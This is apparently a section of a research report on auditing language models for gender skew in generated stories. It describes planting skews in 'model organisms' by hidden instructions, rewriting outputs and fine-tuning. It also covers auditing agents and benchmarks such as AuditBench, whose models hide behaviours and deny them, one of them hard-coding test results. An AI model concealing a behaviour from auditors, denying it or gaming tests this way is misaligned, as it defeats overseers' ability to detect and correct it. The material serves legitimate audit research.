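An audit can generalise better if it covers more prompts. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 statements about stereotypes of gender, race, age and other characteristics. When they rephrased a question without changing its meaning, each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models mostly stayed the same. When they turned the same statements into four different kinds of task, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once.

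They also calculated what an auditor could learn from 200 responses per model. The standard of comparison was each model's average over 360 prompt templates:

| How the auditor uses 200 responses | Average error, points | Pairs of models in the wrong order, percent |
|---|---|---|
| One template | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| Spread at random over all templates | 1.9 | 4.8 |

An auditor can therefore produce a ranking by first stating which prompts it covers and then sampling widely from them, but the ranking applies only to those prompts. The 360 templates did not come from real users' conversations, and a different collection could produce a different order.

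The model that evaluates the answers can matter as much as the prompt. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a demonstration in which three language models judged the same medical chatbot answers, for example on whether an answer advised the patient to see a doctor. Their average agreement was 0.118 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one category, two judges agreed on nearly 98 percent of answers but had a kappa of zero, because both almost always said "no" and they didn't agree on the exceptions.

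The judges could also reach opposite conclusions from the same answers. According to one judge, the chatbot recommended a visit more often when patients' messages lacked detail, while another judge's ratings showed it doing so less often. Both differences were statistically significant. A small p-value doesn't rule out consistent errors by a judge, however many answers the auditor collects.

This reversal concerned writing style. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences in treatment advice by patients' gender or race. The judges were also small models doing a difficult task. Deciding whether a fictional doctor is a man is much easier, so a check against human labels should catch most problems of this kind in measuring the male share.

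Judgments about how a story describes its characters depend more on the audit method. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models for gender bias with three methods. Flan-T5-XL ranked as the least biased when a language model judged the answers and the most biased when a program compared their emotional tone. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan-T5-XL answered that they are competitive, and the judge marked this as unbiased. The judge marked a longer answer from a Llama model, about history and culture, as biased. An auditor who scores descriptions should use at least two different judges and report how often they agree.

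### Claims that one story audit can support

Suppose an auditor collects 500 English stories about doctors from one model, using many ordinary wordings, and checks the labels by hand. If 70 percent of the doctors are men, the auditor can say that the model skews towards men compared with parity, for this kind of story and these settings. This finding is well supported because it doesn't depend on how other models behave.

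If a second model, given the same prompts, makes 55 percent of its doctors men, the auditor can also say that its share of male doctors is lower in these stories. But that isn't enough to call the second model fairer. It might describe women in more stereotyped language, write mostly about men in Hindi, or prefer men when it screens job applicants. A company could reasonably use the result to choose between the two models for a storytelling app, but not for screening applicants.

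## Planting a skew of known size to test an audit

When an audit finds no skew, either the model is balanced or the audit missed a skew. With an ordinary model, nobody can tell which, because the only estimates of the true male share come from audits. The sample-size formula can't rule out a missed skew, because it assumes that the stories are independent, the labels are correct and the prompts elicit the skew.

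To measure how often an audit fails, researchers need models whose skew they already know. They plant a skew in a model, run the whole audit without telling the auditor what they planted, and count how often the audit finds it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of humans.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used a simple version of this to interpret a null result. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, most of them about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or gender survived correction for multiple tests. To learn how small a disparity they could have seen, they planted four in the rankings of emergency patients. The sizes are in roughly the units of one place in a ranking of four:

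| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the analysis can't distinguish the two smallest from zero. This is a problem because the largest ranking disparity in the earlier study the researchers were checking was only 0.067 places. They could rule out a penalty that large against Black job applicants only after adding 12,000 more places to the rankings, and they couldn't rule it out for loans or emergency care. They also planted the disparities directly in the rankings, which tests the statistics but not the prompts.

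No published study appears to have planted several sizes of gender skew in stories and reported a detection rate for each. The severity scale later in this section is therefore a worked example, and its detection rates are calculated rather than measured.

### Hidden instructions

The simplest way to plant a skew is to put an instruction that the auditor can't see in front of every conversation, such as "make the doctor a man in 70 percent of stories". The resulting skew usually isn't the size requested. GPT-4o, as described earlier, gave only the more likely option when told to mix two in a 70–30 ratio. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two probabilities, it switched to the other option but still didn't mix them, so the instruction did affect its choice. Naming the bias, giving examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped. *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes the same pattern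 as a step function, in which a model's first answer jumps from one option to the other as the requested probability rises. An instruction to make the doctor a man in 55 percent of stories could easily make the doctor a man in all of them.

Some models are better than others at producing a requested split. In Jang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came within 2 points of a 70–30 target, while the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B missed it by 30 points. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) proposes having the model write a random string before it makes its choice. A team that chose a more accurate model or used the random-string method would still have to measure the split it got.

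Having a program choose the doctor's gender at random is safer than leaving the choice to the model. For each conversation, the program inserts "the doctor is a man" with a probability of 0.7 and "the doctor is a woman" otherwise. If the stories follow the instruction, 70% of the doctors will be men on average.

The instruction can still change other parts of the story, and a persistent auditor may get the model to reveal it. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an informal research update, describes a precaution against each problem. The team inserted its hidden instruction only when another model judged that the prompt contained the trigger, and it told the target model never to reveal the instruction. To skew the gender of doctors in stories, the program would insert the instruction only when a user asked for a story about a doctor.

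### Rewriting finished stories

A tester can also plant a skew without changing the model, by using a program to alter its answers before the auditor sees them. Google DeepMind did this for behaviours that are hard to notice, such as answers about 10 percent longer than usual. If the prompt and the answer both met set conditions, the same model rewrote the answer to show the behaviour, changing as little else as possible.

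For gender, the program would turn some of the women doctors into men. If the model's own male share is *s* and the target is *t*, the fraction of women it has to change is

*f* = (*t* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

If a model starts with equal numbers of men and women, the program must change 10 percent of the women to men to reach a male share of 55 percent, 20 percent to reach 60, 40 percent to reach 70 and 80 percent to reach 90. Many recent models make most doctors women when writing in English, so even a balanced control may need rewriting. If a model starts at 30 percent men, the program has to change 29 percent of the women to reach parity.

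The program that rewrites stories to change the doctor's gender may miss a "her" on the second page, or leave a male doctor described in words the model normally uses for women. Far more stories have been rewritten at 90 percent male than at 55 percent, so an auditor might detect the higher levels from these clumsy edits. The remedy is to rewrite every story at every level, including those in which the doctor's gender stays the same.

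This method works on any model, even one available only through a company's interface. But it can't test tools that read a model's internal activity, because the model itself hasn't changed.

### Fine-tuning on a set ratio

Fine-tuning a model on chosen examples puts the skew into the model itself. If 70 of every 100 doctors in the examples are men, one might expect the model to learn 70 percent. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tested this on two sizes each of Qwen and Llama, with 39 British and American occupations. They asked each model about each occupation 100 times and measured how far the gender split was from the target. These are the ranges of the average miss when the target was an even split:

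| Training | Short answers that state a gender, points | Stories, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 to 36 | 32 to 38 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5 to 9 | 31 to 37 |
| Direct preference optimization | 50 | 28 to 36 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 5 to 10 | 31 to 38 |

Fine-tuning worked well for short answers. In a sample of 100 answers, even a perfectly balanced model would miss by about 4 points on average by chance, so some of these models were close to the smallest miss the test could measure. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse when the target was an occupation's real workforce share, with average misses of 12 to 25 points.

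Direct preference optimization (DPO) made every model give one gender every time. The fourth method adds a special token before each answer and trains the model to produce that token with the target probability and to write text that matches it.

None of this carried over to stories, where the trained models stayed about as far from parity as the untrained ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's existing associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer text. They trained the models fairly lightly, and heavier training on stories might work better. Either way, a team that wants to plant a skew in stories has to measure it in stories, because a model that hits the target in one-line answers can still miss it by 30 points in a story.

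Planting a ratio in one occupation can also change the ratio in others. After ordinary fine-tuning on British occupations alone, the models were 9 to 19 points away from an even split on a largely different set of American occupations, compared with 27 to 36 points without training. If a team trained a model only on stories about male doctors, the model might also write about male lawyers and surgeons more often. The training set therefore needs stories about other occupations, with the gender split that the model already gives them.

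### The 330 BERT models

The largest experiment with planted gender skews predates chatbots. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, to test a popular family of bias metrics. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. These metrics calculate whether the vector for "nurse" points more towards the vector for "she" or "he", without using the model's output.

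The researchers gave each of 258 occupations its own probability of a male pronoun and put the occupation into 30 sentence forms, such as one about a worker enjoying "his" or "her" lunch. During training, BERT had to guess the pronoun. The average male probability across occupations ranged from 25 to 75 percent in steps of 5 points, and the spread between occupations ranged from 10 to 35 points. This gave 66 combinations, and the researchers trained five models for each. Varying the average and the spread separately distinguishes an overall lean toward one gender from stereotypes about particular occupations. With an average of 70 percent and a small spread, nearly every occupation leans male, while an average of 50 percent and a large spread gives strong stereotypes with no overall lean.

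Before testing any metric, Schröder and colleagues checked that BERT had learned the skew. They measured its pronoun probabilities in 20 new sentence forms and compared them with the ratios in the training text. A model passed if the ratios explained more than 70 percent of the variation between occupations.

The metrics did much worse. WEAT, the best known of them, and SAME, which the team had designed, explained about 40 percent of the variation on average, with large differences between models. A metric called Direct Bias explained about 10 percent, and one called MAC explained almost none. Only a version of SAME made to measure the overall lean correlated significantly with it, and the correlation was weak at 0.21. WEAT compares two groups of occupations, so a lean that both groups share cancels out.

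A researcher who got a low score from one of these metrics could easily have called a heavily skewed model fair. Schröder and colleagues conclude that a high WEAT score is evidence of a stereotype but a low one means little. Without the planted skews, they would have seen only that the metrics disagreed. The result applies to metrics based on word vectors, not to audits that count characters.

A smaller experiment shows why the scale needs a level with no skew. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, trained five image classifiers to distinguish doctors from nurses, each with a different gender ratio in its training pictures. They then used a tool that highlights the part of a picture behind each decision, and counted a highlighted face or hair as a sign of gender bias. They examined 200 pictures per classifier:

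| Men among the doctors in training, percent | Accuracy gap between groups, points | Explanations that suggest bias, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.4 | 19 |
| 75 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 25 | 9.2 | 18 |
| 0 | 25.9 | 19 |

Signs of bias appeared in 19 percent of the first classifier's explanations and 16 percent of the balanced classifier's, a difference that chance could easily produce with 200 pictures. Someone who tested only the first classifier might well have reported the tool as a success.

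### Side effects of planting

Fine-tuning rarely changes only what researchers intend. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. The study ran each model and its original on the first few words of unrelated web pages and subtracted one set of internal activations from the other. When translated into words, the differences often revealed the subject of the training. An auditing agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and the details more than 30 times as well.

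Planting a skew can leave traces that a skew from ordinary training might not, so a tool could do well on planted skews by detecting those traces and then fail on one that arose in ordinary training. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, but it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied these side effects in models with planted clinical biases. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. For each bias, they used 1,500 training cases that mentioned the relevant trait and 500 that didn't, in which the model learned to give the original answer. They then measured how often each model chose the biased answer with and without the trait. They also tested each model's general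 knowledge, medical accuracy and conversation, and compared its written reasoning and internal activity with the original model's.

DPO did less damage than ordinary fine-tuning, mainly because the models kept more of their medical accuracy. This doesn't make DPO a good choice for planting a skew in stories. Wang and colleagues wanted a model to prefer one answer whenever the trait appeared, but a model with a 70 percent male share has to keep writing both genders, and DPO failed to achieve this for Jiang and colleagues.

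Mixing in ordinary chat data didn't help either. The clinical models already had almost no readable traces in their activations, perhaps because the researchers trained them only on the chosen option and not on text about the bias. In all six comparisons, the added chat data made the models' reasoning easier to tell from the original model's. With one dataset, 11.1 percent of the reasoning contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5 percent for the original model.

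What worked best was to average the trained model's weights with the original's:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

The model has the full planted bias at *q* = 1 and none at *q* = 0, but the bias doesn't fall linearly in between. In one model with the age bias, the rate of biased answers stayed between 72 and 76 percent for every *q* from 1 down to 0.8, and had fallen below the researchers' minimum by 0.6. A team that trained one model at 90 percent male and lowered *q* to get smaller skews would therefore need to measure the skew at each setting.

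The researchers then had an auditing agent examine 163 of these models, and side effects didn't always make the bias easier to find. Among models with the gender bias, a tool that translates internal activity into words revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of their conversational quality (a correlation of −0.40). Among models with the race bias, the tool revealed more in those that had kept more medical accuracy (+0.49). These are correlations, so the loss of quality or accuracy may not have caused the differences in detection.

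Side effects can also lead an auditor away from the planted behaviour. Google DeepMind tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The auditing agent compared it with the original and found several differences that seemed real, such as shorter answers and less formatting, but it never found the assumption about gender. The audit would have succeeded if "something is wrong with this model" counted as a detection. A fair test of a skew in stories should count a report only if it says that too many of the doctors are men.

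### A severity scale for stories

Suppose a team wants to know how small a gender skew among doctors an audit can find. It writes 2,000 stories about doctors, each in a male and a female version that are otherwise identical. It then builds five training sets by taking the male version of 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,400 or 1,800 stories and the female version of the rest. This gives planned male shares of 50, 55, 60, 70 and 90 percent. Because the plots, length and style are the same in every set, most side effects of the training should be similar at every level of skew.

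The 50 percent model has to go through this training too. If the team used the untouched original as its control, an auditor could get a perfect score by noticing which models had been fine-tuned.

Next, the team measures the share each model produces, using prompts that weren't in the training set. Estimating a share near 55 percent to within 2 points takes about 2,400 stories per model. This precision matters because small errors have a large effect when the skew is small. If a model meant to produce 55 percent produced 58 instead, a statistical test on 100 stories would detect the skew 31 percent of the time rather than 13 percent, and the audit would look more than twice as sensitive as it is. The detection curve should therefore use the measured shares.

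The auditor receives the models under code names and in random order, and doesn't know how many are balanced. If four of the five models are skewed, an auditor who knew this could call every model skewed and be right 80 percent of the time. Whoever decides whether a report counts as a detection also shouldn't know how much skew was planted in the model.

One audit per level is almost useless for estimating a detection rate. With 100 audits per level, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of about 10 points either way, and with 20 audits the margin is 22 points. If 20 audits of balanced models produce no false alarms, the true false-positive rate could still be 14 percent. The team should also train several models per level and divide the audits among them, as Schröder and colleagues did with their five models per combination, because one model may have an odd side effect that affects all of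 its audits.

The results need a yardstick, and an exact binomial test against parity provides one. With 100 stories, it reports a skew if 61 or more of the doctors are men, or 39 or fewer. A threshold of 60 would be slightly too lenient, because a balanced model would cross it in one direction or the other 5.7 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of audits that report a skew towards men, except in the first row, which counts false alarms in both directions:

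| True male share, percent | 20 stories | 100 stories | 1,000 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (false positives) | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 55 | 6 | 13 | 88 |
| 60 | 13 | 46 | over 99 |
| 70 | 42 | 98 | over 99 |
| 90 | 99 | over 99 | over 99 |

Each column, plotted against the true share, gives a detection curve. The curve for 100 stories is steep in the middle. A model with a true male share of 60 percent typically writes 60 men, one short of the threshold, so the test misses the skew slightly more than half the time. The curve reaches 80 percent detection at a male share of about 65 percent, so an audit of this size that finds no skew does little to rule out one smaller than that.

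An auditor whose curve lies below the yardstick is losing information, perhaps through label errors, narrow prompts or a failure to count at all. If the curve lies above it, the auditor may have a lower threshold for reporting a skew. One who reported a skew whenever 56 or more of 100 doctors had the same gender would catch the 60 percent model 82 percent of the time, but would also wrongly flag 27 percent of balanced models. An auditor who looks only for a skew towards men can catch the 60 percent model 62 percent of the time with a false-positive rate still below 5 percent. If the detection rate is much higher than that and there are few false alarms, the auditor has probably read more stories than the yardstick is based on or noticed a side effect that grows with the planted skew.

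The calculation can't replace the experiment, because it can underestimate the noise. When Hai and Li tested bias probes, one common way of pooling results was 1.4 times as noisy as their formula assumed, so an auditor who pooled results that way would need almost twice as many texts as calculated.

### How large a skew is and how often it applies

The five levels change the size of the skew. A team can also change how often the skew appears, and the two are easy to confuse because they can produce the same average. Suppose one model makes 60 percent of its doctors men under every prompt wording. A second model makes 90 percent of its doctors men under a quarter of the wordings and 50 percent under the rest, which also averages 60 percent.

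If the auditor uses a new wording for each of 100 stories, the exact test detects the skew in either model 46 percent of the time. If the auditor uses one wording for all 100 stories, the test still detects the first model's skew 46 percent of the time but the second's only 26 percent, since three quarters of the wordings produce no skew in the second model. When the test detects the second model's skew, the auditor will probably report it as about 40 points, four times that model's average across wordings.

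A severity scale that changes only the male share can't reveal this weakness. The team could add a second scale for scope, with the skew present under all wordings, a quarter of them or one in 20, and test every size of skew at every scope. Wang and colleagues' two sets of medical cases offer a way to check the scope, because they test whether the behaviour appears where it should and nowhere else.

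Google DeepMind varied the scope of the planted behaviour by choosing triggers that were more or less common in the 50 prompts its auditing agent started with. All 50 were in English, 22 contained a digit, four mentioned an animal and none had a spelling mistake. To find a behaviour triggered only by spelling mistakes, the agent had to introduce one on its own initiative.

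## Whether auditing agents notice a skew they were not told about

Every audit described so far began with someone who suspected a gender skew and chose prompts to measure it. Finding a skew that nobody suspects is a different task, because the auditor must first think to count, for example, how many of the doctors a model writes about are men and how many are women. Developers increasingly use auditing agents for this search. These agents are language models that question a target model on their own and report the behaviour they find.

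Anthropic's tool Petri explores a model through open-ended conversations, while its tool Bloom measures a behaviour that the researcher names in advance (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). In Bloom, one language model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, another acts them out with the target model, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues tried Bloom on ten models with hidden instructions to behave oddly, and it distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. The tenth had instructions to promote itself, but the ordinary model promoted itself about as often.

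To measure the share of male doctors with Bloom, the researcher would have to define the behaviour as "the doctor is a man", so that the share of high scores equals that share. If the behaviour were "gender bias", the judge would give a story with a male doctor a low score, because one male doctor is not evidence of bias, and it could score every other story low for the same reason. Bloom also writes its scenarios to elicit the behaviour, which could raise the share of men, so the researcher should use its setting for fixed prompts. With 100 stories and a true male share of 70 percent, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way.

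### What an agent can see in five stories

An auditing agent works in a loop. It writes a prompt, reads a few answers, forms a hypothesis about what is unusual and writes more prompts to test it. The Google DeepMind agent from the previous section can request five answers at a time and has ten turns. Suppose an agent like this happens to ask for five stories about a doctor:

| True male share, percent | Chance of four or five men, percent | Chance of five men, percent |
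|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 3 |
| 60 | 34 | 8 |
| 70 | 53 | 17 |
| 90 | 92 | 59 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In five stories about an occupation, a model with a 70 percent male share writes four or more men about half the time, and a balanced model does so nearly a fifth of the time. Exactly four men is 2.3 times as likely from the skewed model, which gives an agent little reason to suspect a skew. An agent that followed up every such batch would spend many of its turns on balanced occupations. A model that always writes men is much easier to catch, because the next five doctors will also be men.

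Comparing against a second model doesn't solve the problem. With five stories from each model, an exact test finds a significant difference only if one model writes about five men and the other at most one, or one writes about four and the other none. When one model writes about men 70 percent of the time and the other is balanced, the skewed model leads by that much in about 4 percent of batches. With 15 stories from each, the test distinguishes an always-male model from a balanced one 94 percent of the time. For the 70 percent model, as calculated earlier, reaching 80 percent takes about 93 stories from each.

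### Google DeepMind's comparison of two models

Google DeepMind ran its agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time. When comparing Gemini 3 Flash with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent reported that the newer model wrote only male heroes when asked for a short story about a "brave [profession]", and often named them Elias Thorne. The older model wrote a mix of men and women. Nobody had told the agent to look at gender, and none of the 50 starting prompts asked for an invented story about a person, though one asked for a story about a sentient toaster.

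So an agent can discover a gender skew that nobody suspected, at least when the skew is extreme. It is less clear how often an agent would do this. Another model picked this finding as one of the three most interesting from nearly 50, and Google DeepMind doesn't report how many runs noticed the skew or how many stories the finding is based on. "Only male" may also be an exaggeration, since a model that writes about men 90 percent of the time would still write only about men in 35 percent of ten-story samples.

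The repeated name probably helped. Anyone who reads three stories about Elias Thorne will notice the repetition, but seven men with different names look like ordinary variety. In another experiment, an agent with access to only one model reported that almost all of the model's vampires and chefs were called Elias. An agent might therefore find a 70 percent skew caused by one repeated name but miss an equally large one spread over many names.

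The agent's instructions also favour all-or-nothing differences. The agent has to assume that the models are identical, require significance at the 5 percent level and be wary of small samples. These rules seem to limit false alarms, which were rare when Google DeepMind gave the agent two identical models. But the agent also has to look for behaviour that is consistent across samples of the same prompt, and the example report in its instructions describes something that one model did every time and the other never did. A model that writes about 70 men and 30 women across samples of the same prompt doesn't fit that description.

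To catch the 70 percent skew, this agent would need more stories, a program to count the characters, and instructions that allow it to report proportions. If it spent all ten turns on doctors, at five a turn, it would have 50 stories from each model. That is enough to distinguish 70 percent from 50 percent only about half the time.

When planted behaviours were hard to notice, such as slightly longer answers, the agent almost always scored higher if it could compare two models than if it had only one. It was generally better at finding what had changed than at finding which prompts triggered the change. In one run it noticed that a model had changed how it indented Python code, but not that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal. It could likewise report that a model writes about men more often without realising that it does so only when writing about doctors.

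The agent described in the previous section never found the planted assumption in the model trained to treat its user as a woman. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure for two methods that compare models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and investigates why. The training had worked, because the model assumed a female user when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to bring out the assumption. Kempf and colleagues then collected 200 answers to each of those 57 from both the trained model and the original. Fewer than 7 percent of either model's answers assumed a woman, and the difference between the models wasn't significant.

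The judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one of them as assuming a female user. A fictional doctor's gender is much easier to label, but suitable prompts could be even scarcer. If one conversation in 1,000 includes a doctor, as in the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 prompts will contain about one. These methods would need extra prompts about occupations, and someone would have to think of adding them.

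### Anthropic's agents and AuditBench

In 2025, Anthropic tested three kinds of agent on models with planted behaviours:

- An investigator looked for a hidden goal and found it in 13 percent of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.
- An evaluation builder, which was told what behaviour to measure, wrote tests that separated the altered model from an ordinary one in 88 percent of runs. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.
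- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations in search of anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review many transcripts to identify them.

The tasks were too different to compare 13 and 88 percent directly. The gap is in the expected direction, though, because the evaluation builder didn't have to work out what to look for.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test. It uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to deny it when asked. None of the 14 is a gender skew, so the results apply to the doctors only by analogy.

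Sheshadri and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that the investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, keeps a log and a list of suspected behaviours. At the end it makes ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent.

These success rates don't measure false alarms. The scoring doesn't penalize an agent for nine wrong guesses, and every model in the set has a planted behaviour. If a model with a gender skew in the doctors it writes about were added, an agent that put "gender stereotypes" on every list might get credit for finding the skew without counting the doctors' genders in any stories.

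The agent found behaviours much more reliably when they appeared often in ordinary conversation. It reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which show up in many answers, and it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. It rarely identified the models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. One tool helped by making the target model write messages as if it were the user. In some of these messages, the user said they worked at Anthropic, which reflected the training data, and the agent followed up on this. With this tool, it identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

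A skew in stories about doctors would probably be harder to find than most of these behaviours. The agent would have to think to ask about doctors, just as it had to think to ask about Anthropic researchers. With the right prompt, it can see excessive praise in a single answer, but one story about a male doctor wouldn't reveal a skew.

Even useful evidence didn't always lead to the right hypothesis. One model gave fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. Agents also neglected some of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for continuing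 raw text, the agent never used it.

An improved version of that tool can already supply enough stories. A helper model writes 100 openings on a subject that the agent suggests, and the target model continues each one for up to 128 tokens, which will often be enough to reach a name or pronoun. With a sample of 100 gendered doctors, the exact test described earlier would detect a 70 percent male share 98 percent of the time. The agent would still have to suggest doctors as the subject, make sure the helper's openings don't give their gender, and count the results.

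### Proposing a difference and then testing it

An agent that notices a pattern in one batch of stories should test it on another batch, just as an auditor who compares many occupations should remeasure the most extreme one. Google DeepMind expects that using separate agent runs to find patterns and to test them would substantially reduce false alarms.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that separates proposing a difference between two models from testing it. The pipeline groups prompts by topic and collects answers from both models. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference. Another language model then scores how well new answers fit that description, without labels showing which model wrote them. The pipeline keeps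 the difference if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for many tests.

Pope and colleagues gave one model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas, and in every run the pipeline described the persona correctly for at least one topic. It also reported little when there was little to find. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses from personality questions passed the test, but about 10 of 50 did when the prompts asked the models to complete texts about particular people and subjects. An auditor using only the personality questions would have missed those side effects.

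The score for a surviving difference is the AUC, the same measure as for the probes described earlier. For stories from a 70 percent model and a balanced one, a perfect reader of the doctors' gender would get

0.7 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.60

The first term is the chance that the skewed model's doctor is a man and the other model's doctor is a woman. The second is half the chance that both doctors have the same gender. In Pope and colleagues' case studies, the weakest surviving differences had average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.62, so a 20-point skew would be close to the limit of what their samples could confirm.

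The pipeline might never propose the skew for that test. In 20 pairs of stories, the skewed model would write 14 men on average and the balanced model 10, but in about one batch in eight the skewed model would write no more men than the balanced one. The pipeline also proposes only one hypothesis, which might be about some other difference between the stories. It would be more likely to notice the skew if a topic consisted entirely of stories about doctors and it could propose several differences.

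Kempf and colleagues' method based on language models has a more definite limit. A language model notes the differences in each pair of answers, and the method groups similar notes together. It then discards any group in which fewer than 65 percent of the notes point to the same model. Suppose one group contains all the notes that a doctor is a man in one story and a woman in the other. With male shares of 70 and 50 percent, the man is in the skewed model's story in 35 percent of pairs and in the balanced model's story in 15 percent:

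0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.15) = 70 percent

Given enough stories, the method would narrowly keep the group. If the male shares were 60 and 50 percent, the result would be 60 percent, so the method would tend to discard the group however many stories it had. A lower cut-off would keep smaller skews, and the method's second set of 500 prompts could then remove the differences that were only noise.

### Biases that models do not mention

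*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for finding biases that an auditor would miss by reading a reasoning model's working. First, a language model reads 30 inputs, such as job applications, and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, the pipeline writes many pairs of applications that differ only in that attribute, and the target model decides on both. The pipeline then tests whether, where the two decisions differ, they tend to favour one version. An attribute counts as an unmentioned bias if the effect is significant and the model cites the attribute as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases where its decisions differ.

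Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. All the unmentioned gender biases favoured women, by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Their pipeline could detect effects this small because it had 766 to 2,500 inputs for each attribute, far more than an agent reads in ten turns. As a check, they told a model to apply certain biases without mentioning them, and the pipeline caught 34 of 40. It missed the other six because it wrongly classified the bias as mentioned.

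Stories need a different setup because the gender appears in the output, not the prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that other measurements could replace the yes-or-no decision. The pipeline could, for example, change "a person" to "a doctor" in each prompt and record the character's gender. If the male share rose from 50 to 70 percent, a single test would need about 96 pairs of stories to detect the change, and more after correcting for the other attributes. But if 70 percent of characters were men with either wording, the pipeline would detect no difference. It would need a fixed baseline, such as parity, to find that skew.

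The pipeline also tests only what the language model suggests. Every application in the hiring task was for a software engineering job, so the study didn't test whether the bias would differ for a nurse or a chief executive. Reading a model's reasoning is unlikely to reveal a gender skew in its stories, because the model can choose the name "Dr James Carter" while planning the plot without giving any reason for choosing a man.

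### Why one positive run is weak evidence

A single run often misses a planted behaviour, but running an agent many times and flagging the model if any run reports a problem makes false alarms more likely, just as testing many occupations does. If each run has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40 percent over ten independent runs and 79 percent over 30. False alarms can also add up within one run. An agent that reads five stories for each of ten balanced occupations, and reports any occupation with four or more men, will report at least one false skew 87 percent of the time.

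Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, encountered this problem in practice. They trained small models to have a hidden preference for owls or for Fanta, then ran two auditing agents, Petri and the AuditBench investigator, 30 times each on every model. In roughly a quarter of the sessions, the agent concluded that the model favoured nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. At that rate, 30 sessions are almost certain to include at least one such report. Talaei and colleagues therefore report the percentage of sessions that identified the planted preference:

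| Agent and preference | Hidden preference, percent of sessions | After amplification, percent of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Petri, owls | 37 | 70 |
| Petri, Fanta | 33 | 100 |
| AuditBench investigator, owls | 13 | 30 |
| AuditBench investigator, Fanta | 17 | 67 |

Choosing the most common finding isn't safe either. If the nuclear-energy conclusion was as common with the AuditBench investigator as it was overall, it came up more often than the correct answer. Several runs can share the same mistake or all notice a real tendency that the original model already had. An auditor can check for both by also running the agent on the original model. If the agent reports that most doctors are men, the auditor should then count the doctors' genders in new stories. Detecting a 20-point skew takes 47 stories if it is the only hypothesis being tested.

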